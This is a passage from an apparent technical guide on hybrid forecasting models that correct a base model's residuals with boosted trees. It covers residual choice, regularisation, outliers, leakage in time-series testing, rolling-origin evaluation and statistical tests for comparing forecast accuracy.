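Out-of-bag residuals did better than in-sample residuals on 10 of the 11 data sets, by about 2 percentage points on average. In-sample residuals still gave most of the gain, even though a forest is a flexible base model. However, these data sets are not forecasting problems, and much of the gain came from correcting the first forest's large bias, which a well-chosen parametric model might not have.

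### When in-sample residuals are good enough

Refitting the base model five times is hardly worth the effort when it has few coefficients and plenty of data. With 10 coefficients and 500 observations, the variance of errors on new data is only about 4% larger than that of the in-sample residuals. *TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that fitting a second model to the training residuals works when the base is simple, such as an autoregression, but fails when it is a large neural network that overfits.

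Boosting is evidence that training on in-sample residuals can work, since it fits every tree to them. *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) identifies the two-step case of squared-error boosting with "twicing", Tukey's proposal to apply a smoothing method a second time to its own residuals. Boosting can use in-sample residuals because each step is small and absorbs little of the noise. A regression with low leverage also absorbs little of the noise, but a base model that nearly interpolates its data absorbs almost all of it.

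In-sample residuals also have some advantages over out-of-fold residuals, which are noisier because they come from base models fitted to less data. In a short series, leaving out a block may remove the only example of a holiday or a price change, and the base model then makes an error there that the final model would not. For a short series and a linear base model, the leave-one-out formula is a good compromise, provided that the base model's inputs don't include recent values of the series. If they do, the left-out value remains among the inputs of later observations.

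Whichever residuals the trees train on, the validation data used to decide when to stop adding trees must be new to the base model too. If a flexible base model had also been fitted to the validation data, its residuals there would be too small, as they are on the training data, and validation would not reveal the overfitting. *AMBIT* (2025), which corrects physical formulas for travel flows with XGBoost, fits the formulas on the training portion only and then uses their predictions for all portions.

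### Limits on the trees

The *depth* of a tree determines how many groups it can form. A tree with six levels, XGBoost's default, can divide 300 daily residuals into as many as 64 groups of about five each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 loaves, the average of five days has a standard error of about 13 loaves. A tree with two levels has at most four groups, and if they are equal in size, the standard error is about 3.5 loaves. Shallow trees miss patterns that depend on many inputs at once, but there are rarely enough residuals to estimate such patterns.

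A *minimum leaf size* directly prevents the trees from forming any group with fewer than a given number of rows. The number should reflect how much independent evidence the rows contain. Amer and Long required at least 500 rows per group when they used boosted trees to predict hard drive failures directly, without a base model. That minimum was less strict than it sounds, because their data set had up to 5 million rows and many described the same drives at different dates. As they point out, the number of rows therefore did not measure the amount of evidence.

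A *penalty on leaf values* shrinks the prediction for small groups more than for large ones. Under squared error, XGBoost sets the value for a group of n residuals to

sum of residuals / (n + λ)

before it applies the learning rate. With λ = 10, a group of 2 days with an average residual of +60 gets +10, and a group of 100 days with the same average gets +55. XGBoost's default is λ = 1, which shrinks the same two values to +40 and +59.

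The best weight on a correction, G/(G + v), can guide the choice of λ. The average of n residuals has an estimation error of v = σ²/n, so the weight becomes n/(n + σ²/G), which is the penalty formula with λ = σ²/G. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 100, λ would be about 11 if the pattern's mean square is 9, and 50 if it is 2. The default of 1 is right only when the pattern's mean square equals the noise variance. In practice the forecaster has to try several values on held-out data.

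This argument holds for a single tree whose prediction the forecaster adds in full. Over many rounds, boosting undoes the penalty, because each new tree is fitted to the residual that remains. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, λ is 10, and the trees keep making the same split. For the group of 2 days, the trees have corrected 29% of the average residual after 20 rounds and 57% after 50. For the group of 100 days, they have corrected 85% and 99%. The penalty and the learning rate therefore limit overfitting only if the number of trees is also limited.

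### Early stopping

*Early stopping* chooses the number of trees by checking the forecast on data that the trees are not fitted to, which should be the latest part of the training period. The software measures the hybrid's error on this stretch after adding each tree, stops when the error has not improved for, say, 30 rounds, and keeps the number of trees that gave the lowest error. The forecaster then refits both models to the full training period with that number of trees. If the best number is zero, the forecaster drops the correction.

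Boosting usually overfits slowly, which leaves some room for error in choosing the number of rounds. In an example from *The Evolution of Boosting Algorithms* (2014) that used smooth curves instead of trees, 110 rounds were best, 1,000 gave almost the same fit, and 50,000 gave a fit that was much too rough. Short series may have no data to spare for a period for choosing when to stop. If the second model is built from linear steps, the forecaster can instead use a criterion that weighs fit against complexity, such as the corrected AIC in *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models*.

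The number of trees that early stopping picks can be very unstable. For each year from 2018 to 2025, Amer and Long trained trees on earlier records and used the latest year of training dates for early stopping. Without the drives' own health records as inputs, early stopping chose 117 trees for 2018, 1 for 2022 and 6 for 2025. When they instead used 300 trees for three of the years, in place of 46, 1 and 20, the AUC changed by at most 0.016.

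The exact number of trees mattered little, probably because the minimum of 500 rows per group and the penalty of 10 already limited overfitting. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, while a hybrid also needs corrections of the right size. Adding too many trees can make every correction too large without changing the order, so the held-out stretch should be scored with the same error measure as the forecasts.

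### Outliers

Under squared error, a few extreme residuals can determine the correction for many ordinary days. Suppose a tree puts 20 days in one group. One day has a residual of +400 loaves because of a wedding order, and the residuals of the other 19 average zero. The group's average is then +20, so over successive boosting rounds the trees will build up a correction of about 20 loaves for every similar day.

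An outlier can also distort a flexible base model's predictions. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) shows this with simulated counts, using random forests in both steps. One very high count raised the first forest's predictions for similar observations, which then had large negative residuals. In this example, the second forest helped by lowering those predictions.

*Robust losses* reduce the influence of extreme residuals. XGBoost's built-in choice is the pseudo-Huber loss:

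b² (√(1 + (r/b)²) − 1)

where r is the residual and b a threshold that the user sets. The loss behaves like half the squared error when r is much smaller than b and grows in a straight line when r is much larger. No single observation can then contribute more than b to the gradient. The default is b = 1, which makes no sense for residuals of tens of loaves: nearly all of them would count as extreme, and the trees would in effect predict the median residual instead of the mean. A better choice is a value near the typical size of the noise.

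Aragón Mladosich and Croux (2026), in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression*, measured how outliers affect XGBoost used alone. They trained 100 single-split trees on 700 simulated observations, some of them corrupted, and tested on clean data. The table shows the root mean squared error in a setting with ten inputs. Their method, MM-XGBoost, fits half the trees with a loss that largely ignores extreme residuals, estimates the size of the noise from the result, and uses that estimate to decide which residuals to discount when fitting the remaining trees.

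| Training data | Squared error | Pseudo-Huber | MM-XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 5% with extreme outcomes | 1.96 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 5% with extreme inputs | 2.23 | 4.91 | 1.28 |
| 5% with both | 2.58 | 5.45 | 1.29 |

With 100 inputs, the error under squared loss rose from 1.68 on clean data to 12.28 when 20% of the observations had extreme outcomes. The pseudo-Huber loss handles extreme outcomes but made the results worse when the inputs were extreme. Wrong inputs, such as a price entered in cents instead of dollars, therefore need fixing before the fit. Robust losses can also reduce accuracy on clean data. With the same 100 inputs and no extreme outcomes, the error was 2.71 under pseudo-Huber loss and 1.86 for MM-XGBoost, compared with 1.68 under squared loss. In preliminary tests, LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable than XGBoost, even with robust losses.

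Robust losses are for extreme residuals that nobody can explain. They give large residuals less weight, so they will leave the rare, large effects of promotions and holidays uncorrected, even though the trees are supposed to learn them. If the forecaster knows the cause of an extreme value and it can recur, an input that marks those days is better. If the cause can't recur, as with a one-off order, the forecaster can replace the value before fitting either model. Robust losses also produce corrections below the mean residual when the residuals have a long upper tail.

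Fitting the second stage to minimize squared error may reduce a few large errors while increasing many small ones. Li and colleagues fitted a linear regression directly to the out-of-fold residuals of one neural network. The correction lowered squared error by 2% to 9% on three data sets, but average absolute error rose on two of them and stayed the same on the third.

### Using less of the correction, or none

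All these limits leave some estimation error, so adding only part of the correction often helps. Li and colleagues estimate the weight on the correction from out-of-fold corrections, with the same kind of formula that He and colleagues used. For the second of their two corrections, they compute the weight for each of four time blocks and for all four together, and use the smallest. If the correction would have done harm in one block, its weight drops to zero. *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) leaves its learned correction inactive until there is out-of-sample evidence for it. *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) always applies a penalized linear correction, but adds a small neural network's refinement only under certain conditions.

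The second stage needs a check on held-out data even when the residuals have structure. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) examined the held-out residuals of a linear forecaster on five standard data sets. The residuals were correlated over time, but a regression on summaries of the recent data predicted them less accurately than the average training residual did. The regression's inputs did not capture the structure in the residuals.

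Guo tested in 720 simulated trials how well such a check prevents harm. The base model was a penalized regression, and the correction was a second penalized regression that used only region and income group. A rule used data from a calibration period, which was not used to fit either model, to decide whether to apply the correction in the test period that followed. "Harmful" means the correction raised the test error, and "missed" means the rule rejected a correction that would have lowered it.

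| Rule | Correction used | Harmful | Missed | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use it | 98.8% | 42.1% | 0% | −0.062 |
| Use it if the calibration error falls by at least 0.03 | 49.4% | 18.5% | 25.7% | −0.024 |
| Use it if the error falls in each of three calibration years | 68.3% | 21.0% | 9.3% | −0.022 |

Requiring a minimum gain more than halved the number of harmful corrections, but mostly by rejecting more corrections overall. Of the corrections it accepted, 37% still did harm, compared with 43% without a check. Requiring an improvement in every calibration year worked better here because it prevented almost as much harm and rejected far fewer useful corrections.

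All three averages are negative, so never correcting would have been the best policy in these trials. The trials were deliberately hard. Region had no effect in a third of them, and in a quarter its effect reversed only after the calibration period, so no check on earlier data could detect the change. On the real energy data, the correction failed the check and Guo kept the base forecast. Using the correction would have changed the error in the following five years by 0.17%.

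## How should the data be split to test a hybrid?

A test should give the hybrid the data up to the forecast origin and nothing later, as in real use. *Leakage* means fitting or choosing a model with information that would not have been available at that date. It usually makes a method look better than it is. A hybrid is more exposed to leakage than a single model because its trees learn from the base model's errors, so leakage into the base model also affects the trees.

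### When random folds mislead

Ordinary cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random, so most test observations have close neighbours in the training data. A solar power model tested on noon, for example, may have been trained on 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. of the same day, when the weather was almost identical. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) advises against random splits for this reason.

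Suppose the base model's errors have a variance of 1 and drift slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next. If the trees can split on the date, they can estimate a missing day's error from the errors on either side. The average of those two errors estimates it with a mean squared error of about 0.1. A bakery that forecasts a week ahead has no later error to use, and the best forecast from its latest error has a mean squared error of 0.77. In this example, random folds would make the squared error look about seven times smaller than it will be.

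*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that random folds are valid in one case, when a model predicts a series only from its own last few values and its errors are uncorrelated over time. A neighbouring row's error then gives no information about the test row's error. The paper recommends random folds for short series, where a test in time order would leave the first fits with very little data. The forecaster should first check the out-of-sample residuals for correlation, for example with the Ljung–Box test, which combines the correlations at several lags into one statistic. An autoregression with too many past values usually passes (*lassopack*, 2019, a guide to regression software), but one with too few may not.

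Hewamalage and colleagues add that a forecaster can remove a simple trend first and use random folds on what remains. For a hybrid, this tests only the second stage and leaves out the error from extending the trend. Most corrections also use the calendar, prices or weather, which takes them outside the proven case. Folds made of consecutive blocks are a reasonable compromise for tuning on a short series, but the final test should follow time order.

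### Rolling the forecast origin

*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the forecast as if on many past dates:

1. Choose a first origin that leaves enough earlier data to fit both models.
2. Fit the base model, compute its residuals and fit the trees, using only data up to that origin.
3. Forecast every horizon of interest and store the forecasts.
4. Move the origin forward, for example by a week, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.
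5. Compare the forecasts with what happened, separately for each horizon.

A single split into training and test data gives only one forecast per horizon for each series, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the error of that forecast may reflect one phase of business, such as the Christmas season. Forecasts should ideally be made from several starting dates, called origins, that cover a full year.

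The training data can grow with each origin (an *expanding window*) or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest observations (a *sliding window*). *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses an expanding window because some of its series are short. A sliding window is better when old patterns no longer hold. The two models can use different windows, because a base model may need many years of data to estimate a trend, while the trees may do better with only recent residuals.

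The forecaster has to refit both models at every forecast origin. Refitting only the trees leaves them correcting a base model that is outdated or was fitted to data from the test period. If refitting every week is too slow, the forecaster can refit both models once a month in the test, as long as they will do the same in real use.

Long horizons also need a gap between the last training row and the forecast origin. Suppose the origin is December 2024 and the trees correct forecasts made 12 months ahead. A training row for March 2024 has its target in March 2025, which was unknown at the origin. The last usable row is for December 2023, so the forecaster must drop the 11 rows after it. In real use those rows would have no target yet, but in a test on old data the targets are in the file, and the software will train on them unless the forecaster removes them.

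The forecaster needs a separate split inside the training data to choose the tree depth, learning rate and number of trees. If 20 settings are equally good and the measured error of each has independent noise of 2%, the one that scores best on the test period will look about 3.7% better than it really is. The bias is smaller in practice because all the settings share the same test data, but it can still matter because the gains from a correction are often only about 2%. *Nested tuning* avoids this bias by having the forecaster choose the settings at each origin on the latest part of the training data and use the test period only for scoring.

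### A timetable for one origin

Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024), in *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, use a two-stage schedule that is easy to copy to forecast demand for couriers in London and Manchester. They fitted the base models to 20 weeks of data and forecast the next week, then moved the window forward a week at a time until they had four weeks of out-of-sample base forecasts. They trained the trees on those four weeks, refitted the base models to the latest 24 weeks and forecast the test week. They repeated this for 31 test weeks, the first beginning on 20 February 2023. Their trees (a random forest, XGBoost or LightGBM) take the base forecasts as inputs and predict demand directly, but the same schedule also produces the out-of-sample residuals needed to train a residual hybrid.

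Four weeks of half-hourly data gave them hundreds of rows per series, but the bakery has only one row a day, so it needs longer periods. The table shows one forecast origin, Sunday 29 June 2025, for an owner who has sales from 3 July 2023 and forecasts the coming week every Sunday evening.

| Step | Dates | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| First base fit | 3 July 2023 – 30 June 2024 | Fits the base model to 52 weeks |
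| Making residuals | 1 July 2024 – 29 June 2025 | Forecasts each week, subtracts the forecasts from sales, and refits the base model every Sunday on all data so far |
| Tuning, fitting part | 1 July 2024 – 30 March 2025 | Fits trees with different settings to 39 weeks of residuals |
| Tuning, checking part | 31 March – 29 June 2025 | Picks the settings and number of trees with the lowest error over 13 weeks |
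| Final fit | All data to 29 June 2025 | Refits the trees to all 52 weeks of residuals and the base model to all 104 weeks of sales |
| Test | 30 June – 6 July 2025 | Forecasts the week and records the errors |

The next origin is 6 July, and every step moves forward with it. Each week's residuals are out-of-fold because they come from a base model that was not trained on that week. The early-stopping check also uses data that the base model was not trained on. This schedule needs no gap because the owner knows each forecast week's sales by the next Sunday.

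### A base model that has seen the test period

The simplest leak in a hybrid happens when the forecaster fits the base model to the whole series, computes the residuals and only then splits them. Suppose a shop's sales rise by 2 units a period, from 102 in period 1 to 116 in period 8, and then stay at 116. A line fitted to the first eight periods forecasts 132 for period 16, which is 16 too high. A line fitted to all 16 periods gives 119.3, so the base model appears to miss by only about 3. The trees then train on residuals that already reflect the end of the growth.

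Building the input windows before splitting the data can have a similar effect. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) tests this on daily temperature forecasts from an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Building the windows first lowered the measured error by up to 20.5% in ten-fold cross-validation, and usually by less than 5% with a single split. The folds were consecutive blocks, so only a few windows at the edges of each fold could overlap it. That overlap seems too small to explain a 20.5% drop, so some of the drop may have another cause.

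A forecaster can detect this kind of leak by multiplying every value after the origin by ten and rerunning the whole procedure from the raw data with the same random seed. The forecasts made at that origin should not change. If one correction model learns from many series, the forecaster has to change all of them after the same calendar date. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one series can otherwise reveal the future of another, for example when the same economic shock affects both.

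### Smoothing that looks ahead

Many hybrids begin by decomposing the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Most decomposition methods smooth in both directions, so the trend on a given day depends partly on later days. Suppose the bakery sold 100 loaves yesterday and 104 today, and a centred three-day average gives a trend of 108 for today. Anyone who has that trend value and the two days' sales can calculate tomorrow's sales exactly, as 3 × 108 − 100 − 104 = 120.

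Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves a similar result for the empirical wavelet transform, which separates a series into slow and fast movements. To compute a component's value for a given month, the transform gives equal weight to the values the same number of months before and after it. Decomposing the whole series before splitting it into training and test data is a common mistake. According to *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024), most decomposition hybrids for wind speed forecasting do this.

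Including the test period in the decomposition can reverse a study's conclusion. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six decomposition hybrids on monthly river flow. All six beat the same models without decomposition when the decomposition covered the whole record, but did worse than those models when it used only the data available at the time of each forecast.

A forecaster can check for this leak by adding one observation, decomposing the series again and seeing whether the earlier components change. Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) did this with a 791-month river-flow record in *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*. Adding the 792nd month completely changed the components near the end of the record.

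The remedy is to decompose the data again at every origin, using only what was known by then. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) calls this walk-forward decomposition. But the latest component values are less reliable than those in the middle of the record, because the smoother has no later data. Trees trained on values from the middle will therefore get less reliable inputs when they forecast. The forecaster should store the components as estimated at each past origin and train the trees on those. The trees' target should be the observed value minus a *forecast* of the trend and seasonal pattern, because the remainder from a decomposition is not a forecast error.

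### A traffic study with a near-perfect score

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Decomposition-Driven Hybrid Framework Based on STL for Accurate Traffic Flow Forecasting*, tested a hybrid with boosted trees on 998 traffic records from a New York intersection in November and December 2015. They first decomposed the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder that multiply together. They then used the first 80% of the records to train an LSTM on the trend, ARIMA on the seasonal pattern and XGBoost on the remainder. The forecast for the last 20% is the product of the three predictions. One passage describes XGBoost's target as the residuals of the ARIMA model, but the multiplication makes sense only if the target is the remainder from the decomposition.

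| Model | Root mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA alone | 4.81 | 0.597 |
| XGBoost alone | 4.65 | 0.626 |
| LSTM alone | 3.45 | 0.727 |
| Hybrid | 0.38 | 0.997 |

Yuan and colleagues split the records in time order to prevent leakage, but only after decomposing the whole series. The decomposition computes the trend as a moving average over ten records. They do not say whether the average is centred, but it normally is. If so, each trend value includes the next five records, and the LSTM would be predicting the trend from earlier values that already contain the traffic it is supposed to forecast.

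The hybrid's typical error of 0.4 vehicles is also small enough to suggest a leak. Traffic ranged from about 5 to 50 vehicles per record. If vehicles arrived independently at a known average of 25 per record, the count would still have a standard deviation of 5, which is close to the single models' errors. Traffic lights make arrivals more regular, but hardly enough to explain an error of 0.4.

The scores also don't seem to come from the same test data. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the test observations, which should be the same for every model. It is about 57 for ARIMA and XGBoost alone, but between 43 and 46 for the LSTM and the hybrid.

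So the figures do not show that the hybrid forecasts better than a single model. They also do not show what XGBoost contributed, because Yuan and colleagues did not test the other two components without it. The researchers did not compare the hybrid with a naive forecast or an average of the single models, and when they tested XGBoost alone, they gave it the undecomposed series. The idea may still be sound, but testing it would require redoing the decomposition at each of many forecast origins.

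### Inputs that nobody had yet

A correction that uses the previous day's residual works for tomorrow's forecast but not for next Saturday's, because that residual doesn't exist yet. A test on old data can hide this problem, since the file already contains every residual. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a subtler version, a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. It can't run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five can only use it for same-day forecasts. Such inputs can be found by cutting the file off at the hour the forecast is made and trying to produce the forecast from what remains. Any input that comes out blank was leaking future data. Another warning sign is an error that hardly grows with the horizon, although this can also happen when the calendar explains nearly everything.

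Leaks of measured weather and actual prices from the forecast period are harder to catch because the columns look like ordinary inputs. The best check is to score the model twice on the same periods, once with measured values and once with the forecasts or plans that existed at the time. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) does this for a heating network in Munich, with 208 matched daily forecasts between June and December 2024. For each day, it uses the weather forecast issued at noon UTC before the heat load forecast began. The gap between the two scores measures how much testing with measured weather overstates the model's accuracy.

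*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tested seven models with the weather recorded for the forecast days. Adding this weather data raised the error of all seven at a horizon of seven days. The recorded weather probably didn't match the actual weather. A forecaster who finds that future temperatures don't improve a forecast should check the temperature record before concluding that weather doesn't matter.

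### Data that changed after publication

Statistical offices publish a first estimate and then revise it, sometimes for years. Testing on today's figures gives the model revised numbers that forecasters didn't have at the time. Changing the values after the forecast origin to see whether the forecast changes won't expose this leak, because the revised values come before the origin.

In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) measured how data revisions affect forecasts of US inflation. They used an archive that keeps every published version of a series with its publication date. For each month they built two sets of the same nine inputs, including unemployment, payrolls, GDP and two measures of inflation. One set had the values published by the day that month's consumer price index (CPI) came out, and the other had the final revised values. They refitted eight models every month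 on an expanding window and scored the forecasts from both sets against the final inflation figures. The boosted trees forecast inflation directly, without a base model. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points for three of the models. The random walk forecasts that inflation will not change.

| Horizon and data | Random walk | Linear regression on all nine inputs | Boosted trees |
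|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as published | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 3 months, revised | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 6 months, as published | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| 6 months, revised | 1.29 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| 12 months, as published | 2.14 | 2.17 | 1.30 |
| 12 months, revised | 2.14 | 1.78 | 1.45 |

At 12 months, the regression is more accurate than the random walk with revised data but slightly less accurate with the data published at the time. The boosted trees gained almost nothing from revisions at 3 months and did better without them at longer horizons. With about 200 overlapping forecasts, none of these differences between revised and originally published data is distinguishable from chance. But a hybrid would use this kind of regression as its base, so revised data could make the base look too accurate and leave the trees with residuals that are too small.

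The revisions also changed which inputs mattered. Agyekum and Obese measured the average size of each input's contribution to a random forest's forecasts 3 months ahead. Inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) ranked first of the nine inputs with the revised data, at 0.778, and sixth with the published data, at 0.039. They conclude that the model's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight.

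Two things make these results less certain. Agyekum and Obese report that one revision changed a year's GDP growth by 15 percentage points, whereas real revisions are usually around one point or less. A jump that large probably comes from dividing an index value by one from before a change of base year. If the models' inputs contain the same jumps, the forest may have ignored PCE inflation because the early figures were faulty. Computing each growth rate from a single published version of the series avoids this problem. The paper also does not say whether training rows whose targets fell after the origin were dropped. Keeping them would help flexible models most at long horizons, where the boosted trees had their large advantage.

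Revisions also matter outside economics. The European electricity data in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* include, for each of 36 zones, a provisional load figure reported within an hour and a revised one. If nobody kept a dataset's early versions, the forecaster can rerun the test without the most recent values of the heavily revised inputs to see how much accuracy depends on them.

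### Five forecasts to compare

Every test of a hybrid needs five forecasts, made at the same origins with the same information.

| Forecast | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| Naive: the last value, or the value from the same weekday or month one cycle earlier | If the hybrid can't beat it, neither model is worth fitting |
| Base model alone | The difference from the hybrid is the gain from the correction |
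| Boosted trees alone, trained on differences or another target without the trend | Trees that can't follow a trend lose for a reason that has nothing to do with the correction |
| Simple average of the base model and the trees alone | It may gain as much as the correction just by averaging out errors |
| Hybrid | |

The naive forecast is often the hardest to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series changes only by unpredictable steps, the last value is the best possible forecast, and any method that scores better does so by luck. In the inflation study, none of the other seven models beat the random walk at 3 months.

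The trees used alone should get as much tuning as the trees in the hybrid. Otherwise the test partly measures the difference in tuning. They should also get the inputs of both the base model and the correction, so that the hybrid doesn't win by having more information. The average needs no extra model fitting, because the forecaster has already made the two forecasts it combines at every origin. Storing all five forecasts, not just their average errors, lets the forecaster test later whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

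## How are the improvement and the prediction intervals checked?

If a hybrid beats its base model by 2% over a test period, the gain may come from a few lucky weeks. A forecaster who has stored all the forecasts can check this by comparing the average gain with how much the gain varies from one forecast to the next.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual tool is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each period, the forecaster computes the difference between the squared errors of forecasts A and B:

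Lₜ = (yₜ − Aₜ)² − (yₜ − Bₜ)²

and divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = average of L / √([γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)] / n)

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of L, and γₖ is the covariance between values of L that are k periods apart. If A and B are equally accurate on average, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute the test's popularity to its simplicity, since it is essentially a t-statistic, and to the many error measures it works with.

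The covariances matter because forecasts several periods ahead overlap. Week-ahead forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday both miss unforeseen events on the same six days, so their errors are correlated. Treating the errors as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

With few forecasts, the estimated standard error is unreliable. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a comparison of models for Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a standard correction that multiplies DM by

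√([n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n)

and compares the result with a t distribution. With 24 forecasts, the factor is 0.98 at a horizon of one month and 0.52 at twelve. Even this may not be enough. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimated variance is frequently negative at longer horizons, in which case the statistic does not exist.

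### When the hybrid contains the base model

The ratio of the average of L to its standard error can be compared with a normal distribution only if the two forecasts stay different as the training data grow. A hybrid may not meet this condition. If the residuals contain no pattern, a well-tuned correction shrinks towards zero with more data, and the hybrid's forecast approaches the base model's. The average of L and its standard error then both approach zero, and their ratio need not be normally distributed.

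With limited data, a hybrid with nothing to correct has a higher expected error than its base model, so a test centred on equal errors is biased towards the base model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, measured this effect in 48 sets of simulations where the larger model's extra inputs were useless. In the median set, a test that should have favoured the larger model by chance in 10% of samples did so in only 0.8%.

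Their remedy is to remove the estimated noise from the larger model's error. For each period, the forecaster computes

fₜ = (yₜ − baseₜ)² − [(yₜ − hybridₜ)² − (baseₜ − hybridₜ)²]

and divides the average of f by its standard error. A ratio above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and one above 1.282 at the 10% level. With this adjustment, the median false positive rate in the simulations was 8.0% for a 10% test.

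Suppose the base model has a mean squared error of 100, the hybrid has 101, and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 4. The adjusted difference is

100 − (101 − 4) = +3

The hybrid has the higher error, yet the adjusted difference is in its favour. The two forecasts differ by the correction d, so the formula for f reduces to 2rd, where r is the residual. The adjusted difference is therefore positive whenever the average of rd is positive, which means that the corrections tend to go in the same direction as the residuals. Here the average of rd is 1.5 and the average of d² is 4, so the best weight on the correction is 1.5/4, or 0.375. In hindsight, adding 37.5% of each correction would have lowered the mean squared error to 99.4, whereas adding all of it raised it to 101.

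If the +3 is statistically significant, the trees have found something predictable in the residuals. The hybrid's forecasts were still less accurate than the base model's, so the base model is the better choice if the hybrid can't be changed. A forecaster who can change the hybrid should shrink the correction. Reaching significance would also take a long test. If residuals have a typical size of 10 and corrections of 2, f has a typical size of about 40, and an average of 3 is significant at the 5% level only after about 480 independent forecasts.

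Clark and West give a similar example from real data. They used an autoregression and a larger model, which added an index of economic activity, to forecast US GDP growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. With a rolling window, the larger model had a slightly higher mean squared error (3.93 against 3.89), but the adjusted test gave a ratio of 2.07 in its favour.

Their theory covers linear models fitted by least squares, and the critical values come from tables for up to 20 extra coefficients. Part of the logic carries over to trees, because an unpredictable residual averages zero when multiplied by any correction fixed beforehand, whichever learner produced it. But nobody has shown that the same critical values hold for boosted trees, so a ratio just above 1.645 is weak evidence of improvement. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping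 Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio so that it can be used even if the two models might coincide.

### Testing the forecasts themselves

Clark and West's test compares the models as they would be with unlimited data. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) instead compares the forecasts the models actually make with limited data. It treats the model, the fitting procedure and the length of the training window as one "forecasting method", so estimation error counts against a method. In the example, the relevant difference is −1, and the pattern does not count in the hybrid's favour because the hybrid used it badly.

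The test of average accuracy again uses the Diebold–Mariano ratio. It can be used for nested models because the forecaster refits both models on a rolling window of fixed length, so the estimation error never disappears and the forecasts never converge. The approach also allows flexible learners. The original theory does not cover an expanding window, which suits many hybrids better.

Refitting the models during the test period is essential. McCracken (2019) applied Giacomini and White's test to a forecast of zero and the average of a training window, in simulations designed to make the two equally accurate. When he computed the average only once, the test rejected equal accuracy far more than 5% of the time, and longer test periods generally made this worse. A lucky or unlucky fit affects every forecast in the test, so a longer test only measures that one fit more precisely. With the average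 recomputed over a rolling window, the test rejected 3% to 9% of the time at a horizon of one period, but up to 20% at longer horizons. When the forecasts did differ in accuracy, it usually detected this less than 20% of the time, except in the longest test periods.

When the model is trained on a rolling window, neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the differences L stay correlated over about as many periods as the window is long, even for one-step forecasts. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, suggest splitting the test period into K consecutive blocks, averaging L within each, and running an ordinary t-test on the K averages. In one of their simulations, with skewed noise and 100 forecasts, a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis 26% of the time with no allowance for correlation, 20% with the standard allowance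 and 6% with two blocks. Two blocks are too few, though, because the t-ratio must then exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. With eight blocks it must exceed only 2.4, so eight is a better compromise if the blocks are long compared with the training window.

Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test of whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts which method will do better. A bakery could use it to learn whether the correction helps mainly in promotion weeks. Zhu and Timmermann prove that, under squared error, the null hypothesis of this test holds only if the expected outcome is always exactly halfway between the two forecasts. For a hybrid, the true pattern left in the base model's residuals would have to equal half the estimated correction every time, estimation errors included. That is practically impossible, so a forecaster learns little from the rejection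 itself and more from seeing which conditions favour the correction.

Kauppi and Virtanen tried to use such tests to decide in advance whether a linear or a boosted forecast would be more accurate for a given economic series. They examined the three tests above and several others in simulations and on their 128 US series, and found none reliable enough. One difficulty was that nobody knows whether a boosted model counts as containing the linear one. Another was that Giacomini and White's approach calls for short training windows, which handicap a flexible learner. Because they had no dependable test, they tried a hybrid, which doesn't require choosing between the two forecasts.

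### How little two years can settle

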